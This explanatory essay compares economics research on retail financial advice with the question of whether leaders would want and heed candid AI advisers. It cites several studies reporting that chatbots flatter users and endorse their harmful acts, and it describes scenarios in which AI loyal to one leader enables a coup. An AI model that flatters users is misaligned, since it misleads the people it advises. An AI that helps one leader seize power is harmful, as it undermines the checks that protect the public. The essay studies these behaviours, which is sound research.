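# What evidence from retail financial advice can and cannot tell us about AI advisers to leaders

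## Why compare AI advisers to leaders with financial advisers?

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults before making a decision. Savers already ask chatbots about pensions, and officials ask them about policy. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI are particularly interested in advice to leaders, meaning people whose decisions bind many others, such as heads of government, ministers, generals and chief executives. Some researchers hope that a well-informed and honest AI adviser would keep leaders from catastrophic mistakes. That depends on the quality of the AI and on whether the leader wants an honest adviser and acts on its advice.

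Hardly anyone has measured what leaders want from an AI, but economists have spent years measuring what retail clients (private individuals seeking advice about their own savings) want from a financial adviser. Their studies are some of the best evidence on whether people want candid advice and what they do with it. However, a saver choosing a pension fund is very different from a general choosing a target, as is a chatbot from an adviser at a local bank.

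### The argument from obedient AI

In economics, a principal is a person on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* takes the case of an investment manager (the agent) and the manager's clients (the principals). Writers on AI use the word in a similar way. For Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, the principal is the actor whose intentions an AI system carries out. The argument for giving leaders AI advisers then goes like this:

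1. Engineers learn to build AI that does what its principal intends and reports truthfully on what it has done.
2. Such an AI carries out a mistaken or malicious order as capably as a good one, so it is only as safe as its principal's judgment.
3. As AI replaces human staff, leaders lose the people who might have objected to a bad order or refused it.
4. An AI adviser that tells leaders what they would rather not hear can improve the order before they give it.
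5. Leaders will choose such advisers and follow them.

Writing that makes parts of this argument is mostly about the technology and the danger. But the argument also depends on the assumption that leaders would want the advice. If they wouldn't, the remedy fails however good the adviser is.

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, makes the case for obedience. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Barak would consider the technical problem solved if an AI followed the principles, regulations and instructions it received, in intent as well as wording, and had no other goal, and if people could get an accurate account of its reasoning and actions by questioning it or examining its internal workings. He expects closer and closer approximations to this, but no complete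 guarantee. He compares this to cryptography, where a longer key makes an attacker's chance of success as small as anyone likes, but the systems people build around the ciphers still have holes.

This definition doesn't require the AI to care about humanity or to be incapable of harm. Barak treats intelligence and obedience as independent qualities, so an AI could plan arbitrarily complex tasks and still have no aim beyond its instructions. This is attractive for safety because an AI without aims of its own has no reason to work against the people who run it, but what it does then depends entirely on them.

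Some warnings about obedient machines concern a different problem, which is that they take instructions too literally. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) likens AI to the fairy-tale genie who grants a wish as worded, not as meant. An AI that met Barak's definition would avoid this because it would follow the principal's intent. But that intent may be bad, and Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem" in which better alignment makes the harm worse when the principal wants to misuse an AI system. A principal can also mean well but be wrong, for example about a rival's military plans or whether a bank is solvent.

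Barak concedes much of this. He thinks the world can cope with some badly behaved AI as long as the vast majority of AI computation serves responsible actors and people strengthen defenses against attack. Much depends on who counts as responsible. One danger he lists is an overly obedient AI in the hands of a government. He illustrates it with three people who did not do what their superiors expected: Edward Snowden, who leaked documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency; Mark Felt, the FBI official who gave reporters information on Watergate; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Barak does not expect any government to willingly deploy an AI that would act as they did.

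Barak proposes keeping humans in high-stakes decisions and making sure they do more than rubber-stamp them, requiring government AI to follow the constitution and other laws first, and opening its prompts and communications to freedom-of-information requests. These measures would help against unlawful orders and secrecy, but they would do less about lawful orders based on false beliefs, and many of the worst decisions a head of government can make are lawful. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a response to the AI company Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, Barak later wrote that preventing people from using AI to set up authoritarian governments will ultimately depend more on human decisions than on the behavior of models. He also wrote that complete honesty is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for relying on models in high-stakes settings. Two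 months after that, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that his intuition was that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

A more extreme version of the problem is AI that is loyal to a single leader. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. If AI surpassed top human experts, systems loyal to one person could replace these people. In one illustrative scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on legality. In another, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first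 when the two conflict. Forethought adds that these scenarios need capabilities far beyond those of 2025, and that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be strong pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms.

Even a much milder version of the mechanism would matter for advice. Staff whose cooperation a leader needs can object, stall and bring bad news without being asked. If AI systems take over their work and do only what the leader wants, the leader will hear candid advice mostly when they have chosen to receive it.

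One answer would be to give AI systems good values, so that they refuse bad orders. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson describe a debate over whether AI systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". They argue that AI character will affect concentration of power and the risk of global conflict even if engineers solve technical alignment. Barak is wary of going far in the ethical direction. He wants people to debate and decide on the rules and to be able to rely on models to respect them. Models would use their own moral sense only to interpret the rules in situations that nobody foresaw. An AI adviser is a middle option, since it leaves the decision with the principal and tries to improve it.

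### AI advisers that disagree with their principals

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a hopeful future in which every government listens to AI advisers that help it understand its rivals' incentives and find agreements that make everyone safer. This requires that people turn to AI systems they trust, that the systems use reliable methods to find out what is true, and that advisers and people share enough of those methods to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber lists many doubts, including that AI advisers might just entrench what each person already believes and that nobody may be able to check whether the advice is wise. In a companion scenario about the general public, he accepts that the average user might still prefer flattery, but assumes that responsible developers train the models to serve the user's considered interest anyway. Even then, a client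 who is free to switch advisers can choose one that flatters them.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) comes closer to a working design. It describes how an AI should respond to people facing important decisions and compares this with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, the chief executive of a leading AI company says that the safety team has seen worrying anomalies in a new model and recommends a pause, while two competitors seem to be pressing ahead. The author wants the AI to look for options besides pausing and continuing, point out that the executive's faith in the company's safety culture is self-serving and hard to verify, and ask whether one person should decide alone. The existing models mostly went straight to strategic analysis. The author calls the conclusions very tentative, and one person's reading of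 replies to a few prompts cannot establish how the models behave in general.

Under the draft, the AI should be "honest, not sycophantic" and should disagree more readily when the stakes are high. But it should also drop a reframing that it expects the user to find frustrating, and should base its decision to raise a new consideration partly on how receptive the user is likely to be. A leader who reacts badly to criticism might therefore hear less of it, even when the AI is working as designed.

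### Candor and the demand for it

Candor means telling the client what the adviser has good reason to believe, including what the client would rather not hear. A candid adviser can be tactful, and can also be wrong. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or favor its user beyond what the evidence warrants. It comes partly from training. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers like those that scored well. Brookings warns that a model can learn to win approval at the expense of truth.

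Candor and sycophancy describe the adviser. Demand for candor describes the client, and it has four separate parts:

- Choosing: a saver interviews two advisers and hires the one who told her that she cannot afford to retire at sixty.
- Paying: a chief executive pays extra for a consultant with a record of talking clients out of bad mergers.
- Keeping: a minister renews the contract of an economist who has just predicted that the minister's housing policy will fail.
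- Heeding: a general calls off an offensive because an intelligence officer doubts the supply figures.

Heeding advice means changing a decision because of it, so a general who had already decided to call off the offensive did not heed advice to do so. Uptake means accepting advice when someone offers it. A client can do one without the other. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a senior executive at OpenAI asks an AI how to divide computing power among teams. The AI says the alignment team should get meaningfully more, but the executive dismisses that team's worries as science fiction and asks for help justifying a minimal share. In the recommended reply, the AI states its disagreement and then helps. The executive has taken up candid advice, and may keep using the adviser for years, but has not heeded its advice on the alignment team's share.

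### Why finance is the usual place to look

Researchers can observe each part of the demand for retail financial advice. Banks and brokers record which adviser a client chooses, the fees the client pays, whether the client stays, and whether the client trades after hearing a recommendation. These records cover large numbers of people who face roughly similar decisions, so researchers need not depend on what clients remember or will admit. Contracts and fee schedules show what the client paid and often what the adviser stood to earn from recommending one fund over another.

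Finance also has a benchmark for good advice. Financial economists broadly agree that most savers should spread their money over many assets and avoid paying high fees for funds that do no better than cheap ones. A researcher can therefore judge much of the advice when it is given, without knowing how the market will move. Suppose that a client invests $100,000 for thirty years at a return of 5 percent a year before fees. With an annual fee of 0.2 percentage points, the sum grows to about $408,000. With a fee of 1 point, it grows to about $324,000, and the researcher can calculate that $84,000 difference in advance. A prime minister has no comparable way to calculate the harm from ignoring a warning about a neighbor's army.

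The benchmark covers only part of the client's problem, since it does not determine how much risk a nervous person should take. A client who rejects a standard recommendation may also know something about her own job or health that the adviser does not. If clients often reject advice, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are choosing badly, unless the researcher can rule out such reasons. Even so, the evidence on leaders is much weaker, because the world has only about two hundred heads of government, much of the advice they get is secret, and their largest decisions rarely repeat.

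### Two changes at once

The adviser may be a human or an AI, and the client may be a retail client or a leader, which gives four combinations:

| | Retail client | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Human adviser** | Most of the evidence: account records, fee schedules, experiments with real savers | Archives, memoirs and case studies; few cases and no agreed benchmark |
| **AI adviser** | Experiments with chatbots and automated investment services | The case in question: proposals, scenarios and scattered press reports |

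Most of the evidence is about human advisers to savers (the top left cell), while the question is about AI advisers to leaders (the bottom right). There is little evidence on the latter beyond accounts such as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), on President Trump's reported use of the chatbot Grok. The two cells differ in both adviser and client. If leaders ignored AI advice that savers follow from a human, nobody could tell from that alone whether the cause was the use of AI or the leaders' power. It is better to ask separately what happens when savers get an AI instead of a human adviser, and what happens when a human adviser's client is a leader.

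Adding the two answers together requires assuming that swapping a human adviser for an AI has the same effect on leaders as on savers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that savers follow 20 percent of a human adviser's unwelcome recommendations and 30 percent of an AI's, and that leaders follow 15 percent of a human's. Starting from 20 percent, adding 10 points for the change of adviser and subtracting 5 for the change of client predicts that leaders would follow 25 percent of an AI's. One reason to doubt this assumption is that a saver has to take the chatbot much as the company sells it, whereas a president like the one in Forethought's scenario could demand an AI that puts presidential directives first.

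## What does retail financial advice show about the demand for candor?

Economists have studied savers and their advisers closely enough to support five lessons about candid advice, some firmer than others:

1. Free, unbiased advice finds few takers, and the takers follow little of it.
2. Clients think better of advice that fits their beliefs, and advisers often supply it.
3. Who pays the adviser shapes the advice.
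4. Removing conflicts of interest is not enough, because advisers may share their clients' errors.
5. Clients pay for trust and reassurance as well as for accuracy.

An adviser has a conflict of interest when the adviser, or whoever pays the adviser, gains from advice that is worse for the client. Lessons 1 and 5 are about demand, meaning what clients accept, follow and pay for. Lessons 3 and 4 are about supply, meaning what advisers recommend and why. Lesson 2 is about both. Demand and supply need different remedies, because a government can change what advisers recommend by banning sales commissions, but it can't make clients listen.

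The researchers mostly studied textbook investment advice, and none tried to measure the demand for candor itself. Such advice is a reasonable stand-in for candor because it is often unwelcome. A saver who asks for it may learn that the stocks she picked herself were a mistake.

### Lesson 1: Free, unbiased advice finds few takers

In 2009, one of Germany's largest brokerages offered free investment advice to about 8,000 customers, picked at random from several hundred thousand. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports what the customers did. The brokerage emailed each of them and phoned those who did not respond. Portfolio software generated the recommendations, and the brokerage took no commission on them during the trial.

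The same economists describe the advice in a shorter report, *Good Financial Advice* (2011). The customers held 52 percent of their portfolios in German stocks. Following the recommendations would have cut that to 31 percent and moved much more money into index funds, which track a whole market at low cost instead of trying to beat it.

About 5 percent of the 8,000 customers, or roughly 400 people, accepted. Most of them followed none of the recommendations, so fewer than 200 customers acted on any of the advice. More than a third of those who accepted bought securities the software had not recommended and sold ones it had recommended keeping.

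Effort may explain some of this. Customers would have had to replace an average of 75 percent of their portfolios to follow the advice in full, and Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that many found this too complicated. But the same customers had been turning over 70 percent of their portfolios every year before the trial, so they weren't averse to trading. The third who acted against the advice may also have been ignoring it more than defying it, since people who trade that much would have made many of those trades anyway.

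The people who accepted were more likely to be men and were older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated than those who declined. Customers with the worst past returns were less likely to accept, although they had more to gain.

Many savers do want advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 80 percent of German retail investors said they consult an adviser before investing. *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, LeCompte's summary of an early draft, describes the brokerage's customers as likely to be self-directed, and people who have chosen to manage their own money are less likely to want an adviser. The customers also had little way of knowing that the advice was unbiased, because a free offer by email and phone from a firm that earns money when its customers trade looks much like a sales pitch.

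The trial is good evidence on two of the four parts of demand, heeding and uptake, though on uptake only when the offer comes unasked. It can't show whether clients would pay for candid advice or keep an adviser who gave it.

### Lesson 2: Clients favor advice that fits their beliefs

In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (2025), Schoar and Sun report an experiment they ran at MIT and Harvard in 2012. Participants had to sit through the advice, whereas the German customers could ignore the offer, so the experiment could show what people do with unwelcome advice once they have heard it.

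The participants came from the Boston area, many recruited through their employers. Schoar and Sun first asked them how to invest and classed them as "pro-active" if they believed in picking promising firms or industries and timing the market, or "pro-passive" if they believed in holding a diversified portfolio with low fees. Each participant then watched a short video, assigned at random, in which an actor playing a financial adviser argued for one of the two strategies. Working advisers helped write the scripts. About half the participants therefore heard advice that contradicted their beliefs, and the researchers could compare them with similar people who heard advice they agreed with.

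People rated advice about 0.6 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 9, when it contradicted their beliefs. That is a third of a standard deviation, a noticeable but not large difference. They also rated passive advice about 0.6 points higher than active advice, whatever they previously believed. So the quality of the advice affected its rating about as much as whether the listener agreed with it.

But people who disliked the advice still moved toward it. Schoar and Sun scored beliefs from −4 (strongly pro-active) to +4 (strongly pro-passive). Pro-active people who watched the passive video moved 3.4 points toward passive, and pro-passive people who watched the active video moved 1.6 points toward active. Both shifts are relative to pro-active people who watched the active video.

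They also acted on it when money was at stake. Each participant chose one of six funds, knowing that a lottery winner would receive $3,000 invested in their chosen fund. Showing pro-active people the passive video instead of the active one raised the share who chose an index fund by about 58 percentage points. Among pro-passive people, the active video raised the share who chose an actively managed fund by 47 points.

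The Boston participants heeded advice far more than the people Bhattacharya and colleagues studied in Germany, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. The Boston participants couldn't decline the advice, had no existing portfolio to unwind, and made a single choice shortly after the video. The experiment therefore shows how far unwelcome advice can move people who are made to hear it. In ordinary life, clients who rate an adviser poorly can switch to another and miss the advice that might have changed their minds.

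People can also be open to advice without wanting the truth. Participants with high financial literacy moved only toward the passive video, while those with low literacy moved about equally far toward either, so an adviser could have led them to a better or worse portfolio. Participants found the adviser in the video equally likable whether or not the advice confirmed their views, which is encouraging for candid advisers. But they had seen this adviser only once, on a screen, and had not been paying for years of meetings.

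The lesson's other half is that advisers supply what clients want to hear. Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested this with an audit study, in which trained people posed as clients. These auditors made 284 visits to advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008, asking how to invest their retirement savings of roughly $50,000 or $100,000. The researchers gave each auditor one of four portfolios:

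| Auditor's portfolio | Visits | What good advice would be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent in a sector that had recently done well, with a wish to find more like it | 103 | Stop chasing past returns |
| 30 percent in the stock of the auditor's employer | 62 | Sell most of it and diversify |
| Low-fee index funds and bonds | 49 | Keep it, perhaps with more foreign stocks |
| All in certificates of deposit (fixed-term bank savings) | 70 | Take some risk through cheap, diversified funds |

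The clearest sign that advisers deferred to clients came from the employer stock. Selling it would have helped the client and earned the adviser a fee, yet advisers were not significantly more likely to argue against holding it than against chasing returns. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that an adviser who criticizes a client's employer may lose credibility.

Overall, however, advisers usually challenged the auditors' strategies. In the 206 visits where the auditor had an investment strategy to discuss, advisers suggested changing it in 139 and encouraged more of it in only 27. The evidence for the supply half of lesson 2 is therefore mixed, and whether advisers contradicted their clients depended a good deal on whether doing so was profitable.

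### Lesson 3: Who pays the adviser shapes the advice

Most of the advisers in the audit worked on commission for banks or retail investment firms. They would have earned little from a client who kept a portfolio of index funds, and they tried hardest to change that portfolio. Compared with auditors who were chasing returns, those with index funds were 28 percentage points less likely to be told to do more of the same and 40 points more likely to be told not to. At first, advisers reacted more warmly to the index funds than to the return-chasing portfolio, complimenting clients on what they had done before recommending something else.

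The alternative was usually an actively managed fund, whose managers pick investments and charge more for it. Advisers recommended these funds in 142 of the 284 visits and index funds in 21. Mullainathan and colleagues estimate that switching would cost a client with index funds about one percentage point a year. Over thirty years, that would leave the client with about 24 percent less money. Most advisers brought up fees without being asked, but often to play them down, for instance by saying that 2 percent was not much above the industry average.

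The financial crisis forced the researchers to stop early, so only 49 visits used the index portfolio. Slides by Schoar (2025), also titled *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, cover a larger sample of 456 visits in Boston and New York. Advisers recommended index funds in 10 percent of those visits and actively managed funds in 50 percent, similar to the earlier results.

A critic from the financial planning profession objected that the auditors had visited salespeople, not advisers. The critic argued that hardly any of these salespeople worked for firms registered under the US Investment Advisers Act, and that the researchers had not checked whether they had professional training. On this view, the audit proves only that untrained people who earn commissions give poor advice, even if their job title is "adviser".

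The description of the sample is largely right, and Mullainathan and colleagues had already given a similar one in their 2010 paper. They noted that independent advisers who charge by the hour are often unavailable or too expensive, at several hundred dollars for a first visit. The critic disputed this, pointing to planners who serve savers of modest means. Either way, the audit supports claims only about the advisers a saver with $50,000 is likely to meet at a bank or brokerage.

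If advisers without sales targets give better advice, that supports the lesson about payment. Schoar reports that the biases were stronger among brokers than among fiduciary advisers, who have a legal duty to act in the client's interest. But fiduciaries may also have better training, which weakens this evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign how advisers were paid, so they could only infer the influence of pay from the pattern of recommendations.

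Evidence from a German bank fits the same pattern. In *Trading on Advice*, Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer (2010) found that clients who said they relied heavily on their advisers traded substantially more. According to a later summary by the economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, these clients also bought more of the products that the bank gave its staff incentives to sell. People who like to trade may also consult advisers more, so the advice may not have caused all of the extra trading.

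Clients mind conflicts of interest when they know about them. In some of Schoar and Sun's videos, the adviser mentioned earning a flat fee, and in others a commission. Participants rated the flat-fee adviser's advice about 0.55 points higher on the 9-point scale and moved 0.77 points further toward it on the belief scale.

Clients may not notice an adviser's bias in a real meeting. After 200 of the 284 visits in the audit, the auditor said they would go back to that adviser with their own money. The auditors were college-educated and had just been trained in the basics of investing. Their answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that a pleasant meeting with a biased adviser can satisfy even a fairly well-prepared client. Comparing advisers was also difficult, because in 84 visits the adviser refused to give specific advice until the client moved money to the firm.

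### Lesson 4: Removing conflicts of interest is not enough

The auditors could record what advisers recommended but not what they believed. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund may want the commission or may think the fund is good. To distinguish these explanations, *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examines how Canadian advisers invested their own money. According to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2017 draft, *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, the sample covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013.

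Most advisers bought expensive actively managed funds for themselves as well as for their clients, so commissions can't be the whole explanation. Like their clients, they also traded often, chased returns and diversified too little. Linnainmaa and colleagues put the advisers' net returns at −3 percent a year, similar to their clients'. Before fees, according to CXO Advisory, the advisers did 0.68 percentage points a year worse than their exposure to market risks would predict, while their clients did 0.14 points better.

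Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept investing in expensive portfolios after they had left the industry and had no clients to persuade. This is strong evidence that many of them believed what they had been saying, and were not holding the portfolios just to tell clients "I own this fund myself".

Evidence that advisers are sincere doesn't clear the industry of conflicts of interest. In *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier paper from the same project, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, though most of the variation in what different advisers earned from their clients came from differences in the advisers' beliefs. Money may also influence those beliefs, since a firm that sells actively managed funds has good reason to hire people who believe in them and to train its staff to do so. Evidence of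 sincerity can't rule this out because it doesn't show how advisers came to their beliefs.

Sincere error is in some ways harder for a client to deal with than bias. Banning commissions would not change the mind of an adviser who personally invests in the funds they recommend. Asking for complete candor would not help either, because this adviser already says what they think. The client needs an adviser who knows better, but a client who could reliably identify one might not need much advice.

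Hackethal and Inderst (2015) reach a similar conclusion about regulation from the demand side. An adviser whose interests match the client's can fill gaps in the client's knowledge and point out systematic errors, while one with a conflict of interest can hide fees and exploit those errors. Regulators have tried to eliminate the second kind of adviser. But the German brokerage in effect offered the first kind for free, and most of its customers ignored the advice. Removing conflicts can therefore fail to help clients, either because the adviser is still wrong or because the client ignores good advice.

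### Lesson 5: Clients pay for trust and reassurance

Savers pay a great deal for advice that earns them less than the market. They may be being fooled, but Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) suggest in *Money Doctors* that they are buying something besides returns. The researchers compare advisers to doctors. Most people have little idea how to invest and feel too nervous to do it alone, so they pay someone they trust to help them, even if the advice is generic.

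Their argument is a mathematical model, and its core needs only a little algebra. A client puts a share x of their wealth into a risky fund and leaves the rest in the bank. Let R be the return that the fund is expected to earn above the bank's interest, f the manager's fee, and V the variance of the fund's return, which is a measure of its risk. The letter a stands for how anxious the client feels about taking risk with this manager. The client's benefit from investing is then

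x(R − f) − (a/2)x²V

The first part is the expected gain after fees and the second is the discomfort of bearing the risk. Discomfort rises with the square of x, so beyond some point investing more makes the client worse off. The best choice is

x = (R − f) / (aV)

In the model, clients are too anxious to take any risk on their own, but they will take some with a manager they trust. A client who feels half as anxious invests twice as much. After the manager's fee, clients earn less than the market but more than they would have earned at the bank, so they are better off with the manager.

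Trust also protects the manager from competition. Suppose there are two managers with identical funds. With the one they trust more, the client's anxiety is a. With the other it is a/τ, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the second manager comes to the first in the client's trust. If the trusted manager charges f and the rival charges g, the client stays as long as

τ ≤ ((R − f) / (R − g))²

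If the expected return is 6 percentage points above the bank's, the fee is 1 percent and a rival charges nothing, the right-hand side is (5/6)², or about 0.69. Any client whose τ is below that will keep paying 1 percent for a fund they could get for free.

Gennaioli and colleagues then let both managers set their fees, knowing that clients differ. They assume that τ is spread evenly between 1 − θ and 1, so a larger θ means that more clients strongly prefer one manager. The fee settles at

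f = (θ / (1 + θ)) × (R/2)

If θ is 0, clients trust both managers equally and competition drives the fee to zero, the model's cost of providing the service. If θ is 0.5 and R is 6 percent, the fee is 1 percent. When θ is 1, its maximum, managers take a quarter of the expected return. The overall level of anxiety, a, does not appear in the formula, so a nervous client pays the same rate as a calm one. The fee depends on how much more anxious clients would feel with another manager.

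A model can show that an explanation is coherent without showing that it is true. Gennaioli and colleagues cite some supporting facts. Nearly all registered investment advisers in the US advertise trust, experience and dependability rather than past performance. Among people whose circumstances make them likely to use an adviser, those who use one take more market risk than those who don't.

*Trust and Delegated Investing*, by Weber, Germann and Loos, tests the link between trust, risk and fees directly in the laboratory. Participants played a trust game, in which one player hands money to another who decides how much to return. They then chose how much to invest through different managers, and took substantially more risk with managers who had returned more money in the game, even when these managers charged more. This result supports the link, but returning money is a sign of honesty, while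 the trust in the model is mainly about feeling in good hands, so the experiment does not quite isolate reassurance.

Whether clients get good value depends on how much weight one gives to their comfort. In the model, relief from anxiety is a real benefit, much as a patient might value a doctor's calm manner. Gennaioli and colleagues acknowledge that some of the clients' trust may be misplaced, but argue that clients may still gain if that trust leads them to invest money they would otherwise leave in the bank.

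An adviser can be both reassuring and candid, for example by telling a frightened saver that a diversified fund is a sensible place for thirty years of savings. The two conflict when the client is confident about something false. Suppose a client expects a fashionable sector to earn 9 percentage points more than bank interest, when it will really earn 6 more. In the model, the manager's fee is a fixed share of the gain the client expects, so it rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The client also invests 50 percent more. The manager therefore earns 2.25 times as much from this client as from a well-informed one, and would lose more than half of that income by correcting the mistake.

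This reason for lesson 2 applies even if advisers don't fear losing the client, but only if they know better, which many of the Canadian advisers apparently did not. Gennaioli and colleagues also consider managers who want a reputation for beating the market and so might steer clients away from overpriced investments. They find that trust weakens this incentive, because trusting clients are slow to leave for a manager with better results. In the model, the manager earns more by keeping quiet, even though the clients' loyalty should make it safer to say something unwelcome.

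## Do ordinary people want candor from an AI?

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the US and the UK report using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for financial guidance. That may already be more people than consult a human adviser.

Ordinary users can switch to another chatbot in seconds, so it matters whether they prefer one that agrees with them. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict.

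### Evidence that people reward sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts:

- about 3,000 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from cases in which the forum had decided that they did
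- about 6,600 statements describing harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts

The models sided with the user in 51 percent of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts. Across the first two sets, they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. That figure seems to be in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. On the general requests, humans endorsed the user 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

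The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may be out of date. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the human baseline came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. But Reddit doesn't fully explain the gap. When an AI and ordinary members of the public advised people on the same decision in that study, the AI affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations and the humans in 47 percent.

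Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, to see how people respond to this. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat.

After the live chat, people whose AI had taken their side felt 25 percent more in the right than people whose AI had disapproved, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated their AI's answers 9 percent higher, trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

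Few participants seem to have noticed the flattery. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they judged the approving and disapproving versions equally objective. This may be partly because models tend to express approval in neutral, almost academic language. For example, one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

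The live chat compares approval with disapproval, which is not quite the same as comparing flattery with candor. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the disapproving AI was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". These instructions applied whatever the user had done, whereas a candid adviser would have agreed with the users who were in the right. Some participants may have rated the AI lower because it was unfair.

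The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem, because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The preference for approval was, if anything, larger in these disputes, at 0.64 and 0.90 points on a 7-point quality scale, compared with 0.46 in the live chat. However, the researchers had picked disputes in which GPT-4o disagreed with the forum, so reasonable people may differ on them too.

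One of these experiments also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, chatty reply and others a machine-like one with the same content. Tone by itself made no significant difference to the ratings. People gave higher ratings when they were told they were right, and a friendlier tone would not have made up for being told they were wrong.

### Evidence that more flattery is not better

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied economic decisions rather than personal conflicts. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. These included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

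Each participant first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided immediately, others first talked it over with a normal chatbot for a few minutes, and the rest talked with a more sycophantic one. The normal chatbot's instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. The sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

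Even the normal chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of the arguments it raised favoring the participant's initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent expected such a chatbot to push people further toward the view they already favored.

Talking to the normal chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned toward a higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above people who leaned toward a lower one. The chatbot moved the first group down by 0.11 and the second up by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions considerations that people had overlooked.

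Extra flattery still canceled most of the benefit of consulting an AI. In the more sycophantic version, 77 percent of the arguments favored the participant's leaning, and participants' choices converged by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

Participants did not favor the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, and carried out the choice for a random 1 percent of them so that people had a reason to answer honestly. About 65 percent wanted the same chatbot, and the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. That difference is weak evidence because it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

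All three differences are tiny, and the model mattered more. People were about 5 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on the older GPT-4o.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, to check whether the normal chatbot was unusually restrained and therefore a poor guide to products on the market. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 percent were less sycophantic than the normal chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the exaggerated version. Since 2024, newer models have not been significantly more sycophantic than older ones.

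This comparison covers only each model's first reply. A model may give way later if a user pushes back, and the experiment's conversations lasted at most four minutes.

### How both results can hold

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personal conflicts | Economic decisions |
| Less flattering AI | Tells the user they are wrong | Typical chatbot, already sycophantic |
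| More flattering AI | About as approving as commercial models | More sycophantic than any model on the market |
| Measure of demand | Ratings and stated intention to return | Ratings and a choice with a small chance of being carried out |
| Version people preferred | More flattering | Less flattering, by a small margin |

Whether a study measures demand by ratings or by choices probably explains little. Conlon and Schwardmann collected both, and both slightly favored the less flattering chatbot. There is still good reason to trust choices over ratings, because people often give answers that they would not act on.

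People preferred a typical commercial chatbot in both experiments, even though it was the more flattering option in one and the less flattering option in the other. This is what one would expect if users like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 after users complained, which also suggests that there is a limit to how much flattery users want.

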